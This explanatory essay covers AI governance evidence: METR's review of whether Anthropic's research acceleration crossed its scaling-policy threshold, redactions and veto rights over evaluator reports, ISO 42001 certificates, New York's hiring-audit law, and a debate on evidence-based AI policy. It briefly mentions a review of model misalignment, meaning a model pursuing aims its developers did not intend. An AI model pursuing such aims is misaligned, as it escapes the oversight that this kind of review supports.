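Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the doubling is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power.

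METR had already criticised the company's February report on this subject. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI had fully automated research. It also cited METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic relied on. METR (2026) published reviews of both the original report and the revision Anthropic planned.

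The public version of the August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

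METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. But METR thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

It was unclear from the data whether Anthropic had reached the threshold of doubling its earlier pace of progress. Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI. On a strict reading that counts only AI's contribution, a doubling would therefore become 1.8 times the earlier pace,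 which is below the threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that the company had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

The public can check little of this because Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. The table compares that assessment with a lighter one carried out for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

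| | Review of the misalignment section, October | Assessment of research speed, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | Test scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with staff, over 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

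METR learned far more in the second case, but readers have to take more on trust. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it removed details that could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, and METR could at least tell readers where a redaction mattered. The EU Code requires companies to give the AI Office their Model Reports without such redactions, but only when a model goes on the market. Much of the evidence in this case concerned models that Anthropic had not released.

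The October terms raise a separate problem, the evaluator's independence. Under the Code, an outside evaluator is independent only if it reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any of their conclusions, and they expect different terms in future. But when a company holds a veto, the public cannot know whether it has blocked other reviews.

A news report also dropped the qualifiers from METR's finding on the day it came out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That summary leaves out the word "likely", the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range.

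### What an AI management certificate covers

Some companies also offer certificates as evidence of responsible practice. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under it that cover model development as well as products. The auditors check whether a company has management processes, such as a procedure for assessing risks, so a certificate does not show that a model is safe. Similarly, an ISO 14001 certificate for environmental management does not show that a factory is clean.

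Bodkin and colleagues are more concerned that the audits do not test whether staff understand what they are building. They report that AI writes at least three quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic estimated in August that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. A person can approve work without understanding it, and the company's records would not show this.

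They propose "comprehension audits" to test this. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and interview the people responsible without letting them use AI. If nobody in the group could explain an important part, work on it would stop until somebody could. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

Such an interview would be hard to pass with paperwork alone, which is its main advantage. But no company is known to have tried it, and auditors who could judge the answers would be scarce and expensive. An engineer may also fully understand a change and still be wrong about whether it is safe.

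### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried compulsory AI audits on a larger scale. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the software each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, must publish a summary of the results, and must notify candidates.

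The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.70. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but does not require any particular value, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 could still comply.

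For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the bias audit reports and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). The others had not necessarily broken the law, which covers hiring software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its decisions. The study calls it "null compliance" when outsiders find no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

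The employers also had reasons not to publish their audits. The maximum fine was $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad ratio could invite a much more expensive discrimination claim. The city acted on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with poor ratios chose not to publish.

Gerchick et al. (2025) found only 44 audit reports by November 2024, and noted that even some of the auditors do not consider these audits full evaluations of hiring software. According to the website AI Audits USA, a 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city had checked and found at least 17 possible violations, where the city had flagged one problem. The city has since promised more active enforcement.

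Frontier developers have less room to decide that a law does not cover them, since officials can check their models against numerical computation thresholds. But a signatory of the EU Code has to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. If there is no summary, the public will not know whether the company neglected its duty to publish one or decided that publication was unnecessary. The AI Office will know more, because it receives the full report.

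### How much evidence rules should wait for

New York required employers to publish information about bias but did not limit the bias itself. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call this process regulation, which governs how companies work, while substantive regulation limits what they may do. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and his co-authors accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering models, reporting risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers.

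They were answering calls for stronger evidence before governments act. One of these, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, argues that a risk should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy" to address it. Medicine supports this argument well, since the advice on beta-blockers and tight blood sugar control rested on early trials that larger ones overturned.

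Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence on AI is biased because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure, and a system can work well for years before its first disaster. They also complain that the article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 signatories. Readers should have known about those ties, but the article's argument should be judged on its merits.

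The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted registration, testing and incident reports, although their critics point out that they gave regulators no particular role in these. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the report behind SB 53, which consists mainly of process rules. He and Casper had both worked on the interim International AI Safety Report, but they still disagreed about what governments should do with the evidence it summarised.

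Casper and colleagues argue that process rules can do more than produce paperwork, because documents shape behaviour if outsiders examine them. To allow that scrutiny, they propose that companies give regulators full versions and the public redacted ones, and that courts be able to compare a company's documents with those of its peers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU fully met nine of their 15 goals and the United States one. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare companies' documents in this way.

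New York's experience supports their condition. The law produced a few flattering reports because hardly anyone checked who should have published, and because publishing nothing was less damaging than publishing a bad result. Casper and colleagues recognise this incentive and quote common legal advice that companies should not put dangers in writing. A duty to document risks therefore needs a penalty for saying nothing that is worse than the likely consequences of an honest admission.

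They are less convincing about the burden of paperwork. They call the risk of unintended extra paperwork "practically negligible" beside the dangers of AI, and note that the largest developers have already promised to take many of the proposed measures. But a rule that only repeats existing promises adds little evidence unless somebody checks whether companies keep them. Checking is expensive, and American doctors' experience with performance measures shows that reporting can become expensive too.

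Waiting for better evidence avoids the paperwork but leaves companies in control of the evidence. A legislator who wanted proof in August 2026 that AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research would have read "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public report. Only the company and its reviewers had seen the document with the more equivocal wording. A high standard of proof for bans and fixed safeguards is easier to defend when developers must disclose what they know, so Bommasani's position depends partly on the rules that Casper and colleagues want.

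The EU Code does not fit neatly into either category. Most of it governs process, but it also requires a company to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The company sets the criteria for that decision and judges the evidence itself. The AI Office can also restrict a model's access to the market, but it would have to justify doing so, and much of its evidence would come from the company's own Model Report.
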